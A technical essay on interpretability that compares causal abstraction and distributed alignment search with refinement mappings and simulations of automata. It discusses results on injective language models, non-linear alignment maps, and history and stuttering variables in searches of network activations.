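Distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, finds a rotation by training. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer of the network, and how many rotated dimensions to assign to each variable. Training then repeats the following steps.

1. Choose a base and one source for each variable to be swapped, and run the network on all of them.
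2. Rotate the chosen layer's activations in each run. In the base run, replace the dimensions assigned to each swapped variable with those from its source.
3. Rotate the result back and let the network compute its output.
4. Make the same swaps in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.
5. Adjust the rotation slightly to make the network's output closer to the algorithm's.

The weights of the network never change. Nor does anyone tell the procedure how the network represents B₁, since it compares only final outputs.

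Once training has found a rotation, *Causal Abstraction* describes how to fill in the rest of the map. For each input, the map takes the values of the dimensions for B₁ to the value B₁ has on that input. This fails if two inputs give those dimensions the same values but require different values of B₁. The averaging system that kept only a count and a total had no refinement mapping for a similar reason.

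Geiger and colleagues tested the method on networks that had learned the equality task perfectly, where the objects to compare were lists of random numbers. In practice, researchers try a sample of interventions and report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion on which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Chance accuracy on this task is about 50%. For the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, the best rotation scored 100%, while the better of two methods that used separate neurons scored 73%. Rotations of the second and third layers scored only 57% and 50%.

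They also tried an algorithm that copies x₁ into its only intermediate variable and does all the comparisons at the end. It also gives the right answer on every input, so we can't tell it apart from the algorithm with B₁ and B₂ by looking at ordinary outputs. Its best score in the first layer of the same network was 52%.

Even with a perfect score, the dimensions matched with B₁ might store the two objects themselves, which the network compares only later. Geiger and colleagues tested for this by training a second rotation to find the first object inside those dimensions. In the equality networks, it scored only about 50%. They ran the same test on BERT, a language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs in a single word. For example, "taxi" implies "car", but not the reverse. A rotation matched a variable for the relation between the two words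 with 100% accuracy. But a second rotation, trained to find the individual words inside that variable's dimensions, scored 97–98%, so the dimensions that seemed to store the relation largely stored the two words.

### Comparing the conditions

R1 fixes the visible part of a refinement mapping in advance by requiring the mapping to preserve what an observer can see. Sutter and colleagues similarly require the abstraction map to leave the inputs unchanged and to read the answer from the output in the usual way, although someone must still decide which outputs mean yes. Beckers and Halpern's general definition does not include this requirement.

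Both must also respect steps, but in different ways. R3 concerns one step at a time, whereas an abstraction map applies to the values of all the variables, from the inputs to the output, after a run. Interventions let us test a single step, because we can set B₁ and B₂ directly and see what happens to C. *Research agenda*, a post about abstractions of computations, comes closer to R3. It treats a computation as a series of memory states and requires that taking a step and then mapping give the same result as mapping and then taking a step, which amounts to R3 for deterministic machines without stuttering. The post lists as a limitation that several steps of the full computation may correspond to one abstract step. Refinement mappings handle many such cases with stuttering steps, and our second hidden layer would need a stuttering step.

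The most important difference is that an abstraction map must also work in states that no ordinary run of the network reaches, while a refinement mapping does not have to. The swap in our example produces such a state, in which x₁ and x₂ are both 1 but h₁ and h₂ are the activations of a pair that differs.

Suppose we change the network so that it carries copies of its inputs forward and computes the answer from those copies alone, without using h₁ to h₄. On every ordinary run, τ still gives the right values of B₁, B₂ and C, so it is a refinement mapping if each layer is a step. But swapping h₁ and h₂ no longer affects the output, so the network still outputs no when the algorithm outputs yes. A different map, which computes B₁ from the copies of x₁ and x₂, passes the test because swapping both copies changes the answer correctly. Causal abstraction therefore excludes activations that the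 network does not use, but it does not require the network to have computed B₁ at the point where we apply the map.

Philosophers have faced a similar problem in deciding when a physical system, such as a brain, implements a computation. As Geiger and colleagues recount, early accounts required only a mapping under which the system's transitions match the computation's. Many philosophers came to think this requirement was too weak because such mappings are so easy to find. Geiger and colleagues propose causal abstraction as a stricter account.

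The two notions also differ in whether parts of the higher-level system may have no lower-level counterpart. An implementation may do less than its specification permits, and some specification states may correspond to no implementation state. Beckers and Halpern require an abstraction map to reach every state of the higher-level model. Without this requirement, we could add a variable to the higher-level model that the map always sets to 1, and let everything else behave arbitrarily when it is 0. They do not think the result should count as an abstraction, since it describes possibilities that the lower-level model lacks.

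The network and the algorithm here are also deterministic. The equality algorithm allows exactly one answer for each input and intervention, and the network must give that answer.

### Interventions as visible actions

We can connect the two notions by making interventions part of what an observer sees. We know of no published work that connects causal abstraction to refinement mappings or forward simulations in this way, so the construction below is our own. Four papers are related. *Causal Abstraction* treats abstract interpretation, which analyses programs by replacing exact values with coarser ones, as a special case. *Causality and Decision-making* (2025) defines a "bisimulation under intervention" between models of systems, and *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement* (2024) translates interventions between a transition system and an approximation of it.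 *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2023) uses both bisimulation and the term "refinement mapping", but its mapping translates high-level actions into low-level ones.

Turn the network and the algorithm into automata, in Lynch and Vaandrager's sense, with three kinds of visible action:

- input(x) supplies the four inputs;
- swap(B, s) replaces the part that represents B, which is B₁ or B₂, with its value on the source s;
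- output(c) gives the answer c.

The algorithm's automaton computes B₁ and B₂ as soon as it receives the input. It then accepts any number of swaps and finally outputs whether B₁ = B₂. The network's automaton takes an internal step to compute the first hidden layer, after which it accepts swaps. Another internal step computes the second hidden layer, and the automaton then gives its output. Its state includes all the activations computed so far. The intervention in the table above is now the trace

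input(1, 1, 0, 1), swap(B₁, (1, 0, 1, 1)), output(yes).

Both automata have this trace. The modified network that ignores h₁ to h₄ has the same trace but with output(no) at the end, and the algorithm has no such trace. Once swaps are actions, the states they produce are reachable, so an ordinary proof of implementation has to cover them.

After a given input and series of swaps, each automaton has only one possible output. The network's automaton therefore implements the algorithm's exactly when the two outputs always agree. If they do, there is a forward simulation from the network to the algorithm by Lynch and Vaandrager's result, because the algorithm's automaton is deterministic.

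In the equality task, this simulation is a function. Suppose it related one state of the network to two states of the algorithm that differ in B₁. Two traces would then lead to the same network state but to different values of B₁. Before the second hidden layer is computed, we can extend both traces by swapping in the same value of B₂ and reading the output. The network produces the same output both times because it starts from the same state, but the algorithm produces different outputs. One of the network's traces is therefore not a trace of the algorithm, which contradicts our assumption. The same argument works for B₂. The simulation is still a function after the second hidden layer is computed, because the state still contains the first layer.

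If the network and the algorithm give the same output after every possible swap, there must therefore be a function from the network's reachable states to B₁ and B₂, even if nobody has compared the intermediate values. This helps explain why distributed alignment search can train on outputs alone. The argument applies to other algorithms only if every difference between two intermediate states affects the output after some series of swaps. It also requires agreement on all swaps, which a high score on a sample does not establish.

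Searching for an alignment map differs from ordinary refinement, where a person proving a program correct starts with a fixed program and looks for a mapping. In this construction, the alignment map determines which of the network's activations change when the action swap(B₁, s) occurs, so a different alignment map gives a different lower-level automaton. Distributed alignment search looks through these automata for one that implements the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if the alignment map can be any invertible function, such an automaton exists for almost any network and algorithm that give the same answers.

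## When must a map from activations to an algorithm exist, and what does finding one show?

Suppose we observe a network without changing its activations. If the network gives the same answers as a deterministic algorithm, and its activations at every layer determine the input, there is always a function from the activations to the algorithm's variables. This follows from two results of Lynch and Vaandrager. Such a function exists for every deterministic algorithm that gives those answers, so finding one does not show which algorithm the network uses. Researchers intervene on activations to narrow the choice, but Sutter and colleagues proved that interventions do not narrow it either unless we restrict the alignment map.

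### A map from behaviour alone

To apply Lynch and Vaandrager's results, we describe the network and the algorithm as automata. This takes several choices.

- The visible actions are input(x), *layer* and output(c). The action *layer* shows that another layer has run, but not what it computed.
- The network's state contains only the activations of the latest layer and the number of layers that have run. The output step leaves these activations in place. We include only states that some input produces.
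- The algorithm computes each of its variables when a particular layer runs. We choose the layer, but a variable can't come before the variables it depends on.

The layers are visible because Lynch and Vaandrager call an automaton deterministic only if its internal steps never change its state. An algorithm that computed its variables in internal steps would not be deterministic by this definition. With visible layers, the input and the number of layers completed so far determine the algorithm's state.

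If the network and the algorithm agree on every input, every trace of the network is a trace of the algorithm. Because the algorithm is deterministic, there is then a forward simulation from the network to the algorithm. A history variable and a refinement mapping can replace any forward simulation, so proving that a network implements a deterministic algorithm never requires a prophecy variable.

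If the network is also a forest, with exactly one run leading to each state, it doesn't need a history variable either, and a refinement mapping exists. For a network, this means that no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer. To map the activations of layer k, we find the one input that produces them, run the algorithm on that input up to layer k, and return the algorithm's state.

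The handmade equality network from the last section is not a forest. The inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) both set h₁ to h₄ to 0. This doesn't rule out a map to an algorithm that keeps only B₁ and B₂, because those variables have the same values on both inputs. But if the algorithm has a variable that copies x₁, no function of h₁ to h₄ can give its value, because x₁ is 0 on one input and 1 on the other. To map to that algorithm, we would have to add a history variable that records the input.

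When the activations determine the input, the mapping exists even for an algorithm that multiplies the four inputs together and never uses the product, because the mapping can compute the product from the activations.

### Do a language model's activations determine its input?

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer divides its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a list of activations for every token. The model predicts the next token from the last token's activations in the final layer. Some components discard information. For example, one rescales each list of activations, so two lists that differ only in scale become the same.

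Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, nevertheless proved that the last token's final activations almost surely determine the whole prompt. The map from prompts to these activations is then injective, meaning that no two prompts give the same activations. The proof assumes that the model has a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length and smooth components. For two different prompts, let d(θ) be the squared distance between their final activations when the model's weights are θ. This function is real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals a power series, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero.

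To show that d is not zero everywhere, we need only one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different activations. If they differ in an early token, for instance, we can choose weights that make the last token's activations depend almost entirely on that early token. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore give the two prompts the same activations with probability zero. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts up to the maximum length, so with probability one all prompts have different activations.

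Nikolaou and colleagues prove that the prompts stay distinct after any finite number of training steps with step size between 0 and 1, except for starting weights that have probability zero. Each step of gradient descent, the usual training method, replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L measures the model's errors and η is the step size. Such a step cannot move a region of positive volume into a set of volume zero, such as the set of weights where two prompts collide.

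The result also holds at earlier layers, because the final activations are a function of all the activations at any earlier layer. If two prompts had the same activations at an earlier layer, they would have the same final activations. A transformer that meets the conditions is therefore a forest if its state includes the activations of every token.

Exceptions can still be built by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same starting activations. The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, whereas computers round. To check real models, Nikolaou and colleagues compared the final-token activations of 100,000 prompts in about 5 billion pairs and found no collisions. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart, a thousand times their threshold for a collision. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, added every possible next token to each, and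 compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions. They also found none when the weights were stored with only four bits each.

They also wrote a program, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt from one layer's activations. It tries candidates for the first token until the activations match, then does the same for each later token, so it needs the activations of every token. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without an error, in 28 seconds on average. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies the same task and points out that the task has a single correct answer and the hard part is computing it efficiently.

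SIPIT lets us compute the mapping from the previous subsection. We use it to recover the prompt from GPT-2's activations, then run any deterministic algorithm on the prompt up to the layer in question. If the algorithm gives the same answers as GPT-2, this is a refinement mapping, but all it shows about GPT-2's activations is that they still contain the prompt.

### What changes with interventions

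An interchange intervention tests whether the network uses information in the right way, as well as whether the information is present. Lynch and Vaandrager's results do not tell us when a network will pass this test. If we treat swaps as visible actions, applying the results requires assuming that the network and the algorithm agree after every swap, which is what we want to find out. The network also stops being a forest, because swapping in values from the base input itself changes nothing, so two different runs lead to the same state.

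Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable alignment map exists under five assumptions.

1. The set of inputs is countable, which means that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts and digital images qualify.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer and for every answer, some activations make the later layers give that answer a higher probability than any other.
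4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in an order that respects their dependencies, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
5. Without interventions, the network gives the right answer on every input.

The network and the algorithm then agree after every swap, as long as the values swapped in come from actual runs, which may include earlier swaps.

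The third assumption can fail in a language model whose vocabulary is much larger than its final layer, because some tokens may never be the most probable. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice. They also support the second assumption by proving that a transformer's layers are almost surely injective before training, a result that Nikolaou and colleagues extended to trained models.

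### How the proof builds the map

A small case illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose a network solves the equality task on four binary values and has a layer of three neurons, with different activations for each of the 16 inputs. We number the inputs by reading them as binary numbers, so (1, 1, 0, 1) is 13. The alignment map takes the activations for input n to (n, n, n). We assign the first coordinate to B₁ and the second to B₂, and leave the third unused.

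Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so we can compute B₁ from the first coordinate and B₂ from the second. The map doesn't depend on how the network represents either variable.

Now we swap B₁, with 13 as the base and 11 as the source. This changes (13, 13, 13) to (11, 13, 13). No input produces this triple, so we can choose which activations the inverse of the alignment map returns for it. The triple determines the algorithm's output. Input 11 begins with the pair (1, 0), so B₁ is no. Input 13 ends with the pair (0, 1), so B₂ is also no. The algorithm therefore outputs yes, and we choose activations that make the rest of the network output yes.

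We do the same for the other 4,079 triples that swaps can produce but inputs cannot. Each triple needs its own activations, or the map would not be invertible. We can always find enough distinct activations, because the third assumption gives us one suitable set and any small enough change to it leaves the answer the same. The general proof uses the same fact to choose different activations for countably many combinations from uncountably many options.

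For the algorithm that copies x₁, we assign the first coordinate to x₁ and leave the other two unused. The same swap again gives (11, 13, 13). The algorithm now takes x₁ = 1 from the source and the other inputs, 1, 0 and 1, from the base, and outputs no, so we choose activations for this triple that make the network output no. The unchanged network now passes every test for a different algorithm.

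If the algorithm has variables in several layers, the proof repeats this construction at each layer. The unused coordinates carry forward the information that later layers need about earlier variables and swaps. For this to work, each layer must also keep distinct the new activations that we chose for swaps at earlier layers. Injectivity on ordinary inputs does not guarantee this, so the proof needs a slightly stronger form of the second assumption.

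The mapping in Abadi and Lamport's completeness proof also depends on a stored past. An injective network doesn't need a history variable because its activations already identify the input. In both proofs, we must know what the higher-level system does before we can build the map. The inverse of the alignment map has no counterpart in Abadi and Lamport's proof, since a refinement mapping never puts anything back into the system.

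The two maps also have different purposes. A refinement mapping proves that S₁ implements S₂, however complicated the mapping is. Someone who looks for an algorithm in a network has usually checked the network's answers already and wants to know how it computes them. The map from the proof cannot show this, because we could have built one for any other algorithm that gives the same answers.

### Training the maps

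The theorem does not guarantee that training can find the map. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated distributed alignment search with three kinds of alignment map. The identity map matches variables with separate neurons. The linear map is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The non-linear map is a RevNet, a neural network whose layers can be undone exactly.

The first experiment used the equality task and a network with three layers of 16 neurons. For the algorithm with B₁ and B₂, linear maps scored much lower in the third layer than in the first, as in the original experiments. Non-linear maps scored almost 100% in all three layers. The earlier result that B₁ and B₂ are easiest to find near the input therefore depended on the restriction to rotations.

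Non-linear maps also scored over 80% on untrained networks with random weights. These networks cannot solve the task, so the theorem's fifth assumption fails. But every run Sutter and colleagues used to train and test the maps included at least one swap, so the network's wrong answers without a swap never counted. Without a swap, applying the alignment map and then its inverse changes nothing, so the network does as badly on the task as before. Causal abstraction also requires the network and the algorithm to agree when nothing is swapped, so the algorithm is not an abstraction of an untrained network, however high the map scores.

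One algorithm, which copies x₁, scored about 50% with all three kinds of map, no better than chance, even though the theorem suggests that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues searched 1.28 million inputs for collisions, repeated the search with ten random seeds, and found none, so the activations still appear to identify x₁. They concluded that the RevNet was too small to compute the complicated function this algorithm requires. It scored over 99% on its training examples when trained on only 1,000, but when trained on the full set it never exceeded 55%, even on the training examples.

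They also measured the distances between inputs and between their activations. Among the inputs, the closest pair with the same values of B₁ and B₂ was about half as far apart as the closest pair with different values. In the third layer, the ratio was about one forty-fifth. Training had moved the activations closer together for inputs that the network does not need to distinguish, so a map that recovers x₁ must magnify tiny differences. We therefore learn more about this network from the failure than from the existence theorem.

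The larger experiments used Pythia, a family of language models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but those with 31 million and 70 million did not. Non-linear maps scored 100% even on untrained models of all four sizes. For the largest model, an eight-layer RevNet used as the map scored nearly perfectly at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

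In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues knew which algorithm the network used because they had trained it to use that algorithm. The task was to compute

(x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄) or (x₃ = x₄ and x₅ = x₆).

One algorithm computes the two bracketed conditions and combines them with "or". Another computes whether x₃ = x₄ and whether at least one of the other pairs matches, then combines these with "and". Sutter and colleagues call the first And-Or-And and the second And-Or. They trained one network to store the intermediate variables of And-Or-And in its second layer, and another to store those of And-Or there. The approximate scores in that layer were as follows.

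| Network's algorithm | Algorithm tested | Identity and linear maps | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | And-Or-And | 100% | 100% |
| And-Or-And | And-Or | 75% | almost 100% |
| And-Or | And-Or | 100% | 100% |
| And-Or | And-Or-And | 65% | 100% |

The restricted maps identified the right algorithm both times. The non-linear map could not tell the two apart.

### Putnam's argument

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open system, even a rock, implements every finite automaton. The system is never in the same state twice, so we can map its state at each moment to whatever state the automaton should be in. Putnam's mapping needs states that never repeat, much as the mapping for a network needs activations that identify the input. David Chalmers replied that an implementation must also behave correctly in situations that did not arise. He also held that the automaton's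 state should have several parts, each matched with a separate part of the system, and that the system's parts should affect one another as the automaton's do. As Geiger and colleagues recount, many philosophers assumed that such causal requirements would block Putnam's argument. Interchange interventions test these requirements by changing one part at a time. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that the requirements are not enough to block the argument if any invertible function may define the parts.

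### Which maps should count?

The most common answer is to allow only linear alignment maps, and the experiment with the two known algorithms supports it. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model using a variable that it represents non-linearly. But small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, can learn to store the item as a direction and its position as a magnitude. No rotation separates the positions, so a linear search would miss these variables.

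Researchers also disagree about what counts as linear. Some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. Sutter and colleagues list this as non-linear, while Geiger and colleagues cite it as linear but multi-dimensional. A rotation can isolate the plane that contains the circle, so distributed alignment search could find that plane if we assigned the variable two dimensions.

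In the Pythia experiments, even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests to Sutter and colleagues that the maps had learned part of the task themselves. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which its linear maps, both from the activations and back to them, may not lengthen any vector. This rules out maps that work by magnifying a very faint signal.

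Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a class of permitted functions and leave the choice of class open. One of their examples shows why the choice is difficult. A circuit for the equality task has two internal variables. D₁ is whether x₁ = x₂, and D₂ is the final answer, which the circuit computes directly from all four inputs and copies to the output. The circuit never computes whether x₃ = x₄ as a separate step. However, D₁ equals D₂ exactly when x₃ = x₄, so the invertible function from (D₁, D₂) to (D₁, whether D₁ = D₂) gives B₁ (whether x₁ = x₂) and B₂ (whether x₃ = x₄).

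If we permit this function, the circuit implements the algorithm that compares B₁ with B₂, but interventions become more complicated. To set B₁ to yes, we must set D₁ to yes and replace the rule for D₂ with one that checks only whether x₃ = x₄. Geiger and colleagues suggest settling such cases by asking which descriptions help us predict what a system will do in new situations.

Another option is to allow any map but account for its complexity. For the largest Pythia model, RevNets with one or two layers reached perfect scores only as training advanced, and linear maps came close only at the end. The simplest map that works therefore changes as the model learns, even though the eight-layer map's score hardly changes. This approach requires deciding how much accuracy justifies how much complexity. Researchers had the same debate about probes, which are small models trained to predict a variable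 from activations. They proposed measuring how much a probe can memorize, or how many bits it takes to describe, but according to Sutter and colleagues they never settled the question. Manolios's advice to use simple refinement maps doesn't settle it either.

We can also test the map on inputs unlike its training data. The map in the proof is little more than a table of numbered inputs, so it provides no way to handle an input outside the table. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but the names in them were not. When Sutter and colleagues tested the 410-million-parameter model with names absent from the map's training data, the non-linear map failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, it still scored 100%, and the linear map did reasonably well.

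This is the clearest difference found between a trained and an untrained model using any non-linear map, but the choice of test matters. In the equality task, the test inputs were new random numbers, and the maps for untrained networks still scored over 80%. A RevNet can learn to compare two lists of numbers in general and then perform the comparison itself, so testing on new inputs exposes a map that has memorized its examples but not one that has learned the task.

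Finally, we might accept that several algorithms fit the same network. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Méloux and colleagues, which showed that this happens and that one algorithm can match several parts of a network. Some of these cases are harmless. For example, a network that computes B₁ and B₂ and then compares them also implements a coarser algorithm that computes B₁ and does everything else in one step. But the algorithm that copies x₁ is a real alternative, because it keeps information that B₁ and B₂ discard.

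*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions does not establish where the network represents each variable. For that we also need the separate groups of a constructive abstraction. An alignment map provides such groups only after changing the coordinates, so the more freely it can change them, the less we learn from the groups about the original neurons.

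## What would history and stuttering variables mean in a search of activations?

In a search of activations, a history variable lets the map read the input or earlier activations in addition to the ones under study. A stuttering variable lets the map return several of the algorithm's states, one after another, while the network computes a single layer. Adding either one can turn a failed match into a successful one without changing the network, so we need to know what we can conclude from such a match. We know of no published work that applies auxiliary variables to activations in this way. The toy examples below and the conclusions we draw about auxiliary variables from published experiments are our own.

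### Which activations are the state?

Whether a map needs a history variable depends on what we count as the network's state. A state is complete if, together with any later inputs, it determines everything the network will do next. In a recurrent network, the complete state is the hidden state, a single list of numbers. The network computes each new hidden state from the previous one and the next input, and carries nothing else forward.

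For a transformer, the choice of state is less obvious. Researchers often study one layer's activations for one token, but these are not a complete state, because the next layer's activations also depend on those of earlier tokens. If each step is a layer, the activations of all tokens at that layer are a complete state. If each step is a token, the complete state is the cache, which stores numbers from every earlier token at every layer for later tokens to use. As *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models* (2026) points out, the cache grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while a recurrent state stays the same size.

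If we search an incomplete state, a map may need a history variable only to supply information that the network stores in the part we left out. For example, the variable might record an earlier token whose activations are still in the cache, where the network uses them to process later tokens. We should therefore choose a complete state before concluding that the network lacks that information.

A transformer's activations almost surely determine its prompt, so for any deterministic algorithm we propose, a map that reads the whole cache never needs a history variable. A recurrent network with only a few possible states is a clearer example of where one might be needed.

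### A parity bit and a count

Suppose a recurrent network has one activation h, which starts at 0, and reads inputs x that are each 0 or 1. After each input it computes

h′ = max(0, h − x) + max(0, x − h),

and outputs the result. An input of 0 leaves h unchanged and an input of 1 switches it, so h is the parity of the number of 1s so far. The proposed algorithm keeps a count c of the 1s, modulo 8, and outputs 0 if c is even and 1 if c is odd.

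| Input | h in the network | c in the algorithm | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The outputs agree on every input, but h is 0 for several counts, including 0, 2 and 4, so no function of h gives the count. After a long random input, the four even counts are about equally likely when h is 0, so the best guess is right only about a quarter of the time.

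As with Abadi and Lamport's three-bit clock, if we add a history variable k that counts the 1s modulo 8, we can define a refinement mapping by setting c = k, though the network itself still stores one bit.

### What an intervention can reach

After the inputs 1, 1, the network has h = 0 and the history variable k is 2. Changing the algorithm's count from 2 to 3 changes its output from 0 to 1, but changing k from 2 to 3 leaves the network's output at 0, because the network never reads k.

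The same is true of any history variable, because conditions H3 and H4 ensure that the original system can take exactly the same steps as before, whatever the record contains. No intervention on the network can change its behaviour through an auxiliary variable. An algorithm that fits the network only when auxiliary variables are added therefore describes the network's behaviour but not what it stores.

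Interchange interventions can miss this. Suppose we match h with c and swap them together. The swap gives the network the source's parity and the algorithm the source's count. The algorithm's later outputs depend only on whether its count is even, so the network and the algorithm agree after every swap, and distributed alignment search would score 100% for a count that the network does not contain. The error appears only when we try to fill in the abstraction map, because h = 0 would have to stand for four different counts.

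More generally, suppose two input sequences leave a deterministic network in the same complete state but leave a deterministic algorithm in different states. Given the same further inputs, the network produces the same outputs in both cases, and so must the algorithm if it always agrees with the network. So a map from complete states needs a history variable only for differences that can't affect later outputs, whatever the further inputs. We could merge the algorithm's states that differ only in this way and get a smaller algorithm with the same outputs. In this example, the smaller algorithm keeps only the parity, and Jones's term "implementation bias" fits the unnecessary count.

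Interventions can reveal such a difference if they change only part of the algorithm's state. Suppose an algorithm keeps two parities, p for the odd-numbered inputs and q for the even-numbered ones, and outputs 1 when they differ. It also agrees with the network on every input. After 1, 1 both parities are 1, and after 0, 0 both are 0, but h is 0 either way. If an intervention then replaces p with 0 from a source, the algorithm outputs 1 in the first case, because p and q now differ, and 0 in the second. The network starts from the same state in both cases, so the same replacement must give the same output, and the network must disagree with the algorithm at least once. No alignment map, however complicated, can prevent this. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues does not apply, because it assumes that different inputs produce different activations.

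### Absent, hard to read, or unused

To prove that a variable is auxiliary, we need two inputs that leave the network in the same complete state but require different values of the variable. A failed search is not enough, because the network may contain the information in a form that the search could not detect.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, give an example. They trained language models to work out the order of some objects after a series of rearrangements. Every rearrangement has a parity, even or odd, depending on the number of two-object swaps needed to produce it. In some of the models, a linear probe could recover the final order but no linear probe could recover its parity, even though the parity can be calculated from the order.

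Information can also be easy to read from activations even when the model doesn't use it. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that describe the contents of seven boxes, add, remove or move objects, and then ask what one box contains. In CodeLlama-13B, probes could tell that the prompt had removed an object from a box from the activations at either the object's name or the box's number. Erasing the information the probes had used made the model list the object again when it was erased at the object's name in the early layers, but not when it was erased at the box's number.

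This result also predicted errors. If the model marks the object as removed without using the box's number, "Remove the hat from Box 0" should make it treat a hat in Box 3 as removed. This happened in 84% of such prompts, and in 49% with the larger Llama-3.1-70B.

An untrained network can also pass a decoding test. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a random process with four hidden states. X grouped the activations into four clusters and used them to estimate how often the process moves between states. When the symbols revealed the hidden states fairly clearly, the error was 0.114 for trained networks and 0.120 for untrained ones, compared with 0.379 for shuffled labels. In a separate test, X predicted the probabilities of the hidden states slightly better from the last four symbols than from the trained networks' activations.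 A map that reads those symbols directly uses a history variable, so good predictions alone do not show that the network stores the hidden state.

Swapping activations gave better evidence. Replacing an activation with one from a different cluster changed the trained network's output more than replacing it with one from the same cluster. The difference was large when the symbols were clear and almost disappeared when they were not.

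The tests therefore separate the cases as follows.

| Variable | Can some decoder recover it from the complete state? | Does changing it in the network have the effect the algorithm predicts? |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary only | no | there is nothing in the network to change |
| Present but unused | yes | no |
| Stored and used | yes | yes |

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied networks that read between 1 and 20 tokens and then had to produce the same number of response tokens. Using distributed alignment search, they found that recurrent networks store and use a count in part of their hidden state. The count rises with each token read and falls with each response. How closely that part of the hidden state matched a count varied with the task and the network.

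Two-layer transformers instead solved the same task by giving every earlier token a value of 1 or −1 and adding the values again at each step. The sum may be present at one step, but the next step does not start from it, so changing it should not change later sums, whereas a change to a recurrent network's count carries forward.

### Several steps in one layer

If a network takes more steps than the algorithm, we can map the extra layers to ordinary stuttering steps. If the network takes fewer, like the ten-second clock, we can add a stuttering variable or, as Lynch and Vaandrager do, let one network step match several algorithm steps. Neither method requires the network to compute the algorithm's intermediate states.

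If the counting algorithm reads eight inputs in order, its states are the eight running totals. A three-layer network computes the same totals in parallel. In layers 1, 2 and 3, each position takes its number from the previous layer and adds the number 1, 2 or 4 places to its left in that layer, respectively, if there is one.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
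| Input | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Layer 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Layer 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The last row contains all the running totals. The algorithm has reached the first total at the input, and we can match layers 1, 2 and 3 with the second, fourth and eighth totals. Layer 3 covers four steps of the algorithm. A stuttering variable can add three steps before it, in which the map returns the fifth, sixth and seventh totals. The map can calculate these from layer 2. For example, the fifth total is the sum of the numbers in positions 1 and 5, or 1 + 3 = 4. This proves that the network's answer is one the sequential algorithm could give.

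Interventions show that the network does not count one input at a time. Suppose we raise the third total in layer 2 from 2 to 3. In the sequential algorithm, every later total rises by 1, and the final answer becomes 7. In the network, position 8 does not read position 3 at the next layer, so the answer stays 6. Raising the fourth total does change the answer to 7, but the fifth, sixth and seventh totals stay the same.

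So all eight totals occur in the network, but the final answer depends on only some of them. An algorithm that goes from the first total to the second, fourth and eighth describes this chain without a stuttering variable. If we want to know how the network computes its answer, we should choose this algorithm instead of adding imaginary steps to match the other one.

### Shortcuts to automata

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can always follow an automaton through T steps with a number of layers proportional to log T, whereas the obvious method uses one layer per step.

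Their construction works like our three-layer example. The 3 in position 5 of layer 2 means "add 3", the combined effect of inputs 2 to 5, rather than a running total. The layers in the construction also combine functions from states to states, and apply a combined function to the starting state only when it covers the whole sequence so far.

A network can simulate many automata with a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is. These automata break down into modular counters and memory units that inputs can reset, and the network runs one component over the whole sequence before it starts the next. To track rearrangements of three objects, for example, it can first compute the parity at every position and then use a count modulo 3 to find the rest. It therefore computes part of the last state before it has computed all of the second. A stuttering variable can still make the sequential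 algorithm's states appear in order, but the map has to assemble each state from its parts.

Liu and colleagues then trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. The networks had to give the state after every input. For each automaton, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind. With at most 16 layers for 100 inputs, the networks could not have used one layer per step.

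In theory, one layer is enough to compute parity. The network counts the 1s before each position and then checks whether the count is even. This reverses our first example, because here the network has a count and the algorithm keeps only the parity. The parity is a function of the count, so the map needs no history variable.

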